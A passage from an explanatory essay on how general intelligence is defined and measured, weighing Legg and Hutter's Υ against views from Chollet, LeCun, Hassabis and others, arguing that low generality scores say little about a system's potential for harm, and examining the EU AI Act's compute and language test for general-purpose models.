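Chollet also limits the range of tasks. He wants to measure "human-like general intelligence" and designed his test, ARC, around knowledge as close as possible to what people are born with. Υ includes every computable task, and no person would ever care about most of them. A table learner that does well in abstract two-button games raises its Υ score without becoming general in Chollet's sense. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-wrote, reports that Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". The paper calls this a contradiction in terms, since a definition that covers only human abilities isn't general.

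LeCun had made the point more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, saying that general intelligence does not exist because human intelligence is itself highly specialised, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. People are bad at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. He thinks people still feel general because they never notice the many problems they can't imagine, as Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports.

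Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains come close to this. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns.

If Hassabis is right about the distinction, a low Υ doesn't show a lack of generality either. Υ measures the reward an agent earns, and many environments give most of their reward early, so an architecture that could learn anything but needs a million cycles to get started might score poorly. The table learner could never learn to alternate between two actions, so it isn't general in Hassabis's sense, but it still outscores the protein model on the assumed figures.

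LeCun and his co-authors reply that they don't confuse the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain could in principle compute anything, it has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* labels Legg and Hutter's definition "Not Feasible", since no system with finite resources could be strong at all computable tasks. This is a good objection to universal intelligence as a goal for engineers, but it is less damaging to Υ as a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

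The paper also argues that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. That is true if it spreads the energy evenly, but Υ gives tasks very unequal weights, so an agent could concentrate on the few that count most. The paper's more practical argument is that unrelated tasks can interfere with one another when one network has to learn them all. The authors expect that a system trained to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist unless it contains something like a specialist. AlphaFold is their main example of what specialisation can achieve.

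On this view, calling AlphaFold narrow is hardly a criticism, since people are narrow too. The authors propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they measure by how quickly a system learns new tasks, including useful ones that people can't do. But a frozen protein model doesn't learn new tasks, so their best example of a specialist would do badly on this measure. They could reply that the goal applies to the system that produces specialists. They also don't say what makes a task useful, which would have to be settled before anyone could measure progress towards their goal.

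The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any single number can capture general intelligence. They accept a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, but say that any weighting of all the goals and environments would be arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model would give a very different result. They say that judging a self-driving car by how it does in a chess tournament is like a dolphin blaming people for their poor skills in the sea.

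They still think that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This is probably the most defensible basis for calling AlphaFold narrow. It does one kind of thing and a person does many under many different ways of counting tasks, and that consistency is better evidence than any one score. They also warn against drawing conclusions from isolated results, because an AI system may fail an apparently obvious task and still be highly capable in general, or do extremely well on an IQ test without having any broad abilities.

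Some writers define general intelligence in a way that excludes specialists whatever their score. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) combines Legg and Hutter's idea with Chollet's and defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. Bakshi notes that this "excludes narrow specialists", which follows from the words "any domain".

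### Why a low score does not limit harm

Treating a low score as a sign that a system is safe would be a more serious mistake. Suppose two protein-design models have the same wrapper and constant fallback, but one can design only harmless enzymes while the other can also design dangerous toxins. Their scores differ by at most W on the original measure and 2W on a symmetric one. If W is 2^(−300), the difference is below 10^(−90) on either measure. Even great skill in biology has almost no weight, so no one could tell from the scores alone which model was dangerous.

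The harm a specialist system can do also depends on who uses it. A protein model can be dangerous without pursuing goals or adapting to new situations, because someone else can choose the target and use the result. A chemist with a harmful plan and a superhuman design tool may be far more dangerous than either alone, but Υ measures only the reward the model receives for its own actions, so the tool's score is the same whoever uses it.

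Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant", which she uses for AI systems that are superhuman in restricted applications and far below human ability elsewhere. She groups savants with superintelligent systems as forms of "hyperintelligence". A linear scale from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence puts savants at the bottom, although they exceed every person at something that may matter a great deal.

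A low score might be weak evidence against one particular danger, that a system will adapt its plans to unfamiliar situations to get more reward. A frozen language model that scores zero on a symmetric measure can still write malicious code or a convincing fraudulent email. A table learner with two buttons to press probably scores above zero on that measure, and so higher than the language model, but it can do almost no damage. If a regulator exempted every system that scored below a table learner, the exemption would probably cover all frozen protein models, including the most dangerous ones.

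### A legal test for general-purpose models

Regulators need a workable test of generality. The European Union's AI Act places special obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. On 18 July, the European Commission published *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, by the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

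SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarises the test. A model counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on a computer.
- It can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

By these criteria, a weather model is not a general-purpose model. Its output is a grid of temperatures, winds and other quantities, so it fails the second condition however much computing power its training used. A protein model that outputs coordinates fails it for the same reason.

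Of the five systems in the first table, only the frozen language model could meet both conditions. The protein model with a learner as its fallback would not, although its Υ is much closer to the learner's than to an ordinary protein model's. The legal test therefore matches everyday judgement where Υ does not. It is also easy to apply, because a developer can estimate the number of training operations and see what kind of output the model produces without knowing the length of a shortest program or choosing a reference machine.

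The computing threshold and the language condition are both substitutes for measuring generality directly, which is harder. The European Commission describes general-purpose models as ones that people can use for a variety of tasks and build into a wide array of AI systems. Generating language is a reasonable sign of this, because people can express so many tasks in words. But a model that produced only motor commands could run a household robot through hundreds of chores and still fail the language condition. A large language model trained only to write weather reports might meet both conditions. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission calls the computing threshold an "indicative criterion", which suggests that it doesn't settle every case by itself.

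The fixed number will also become outdated. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that, because of better algorithms, the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 9 × 10^23 operations two years later using 10^23. The second model would be at the edge of the definition despite being equally capable.

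The Commission's test identifies models that many other companies are likely to build on, and the obligations suit that purpose, such as giving information to providers who want to integrate the model into their own systems. A protein-design model may fall outside this category and still be dangerous, so rules about biological harm would need their own criteria, such as what the model can design and who can use it.
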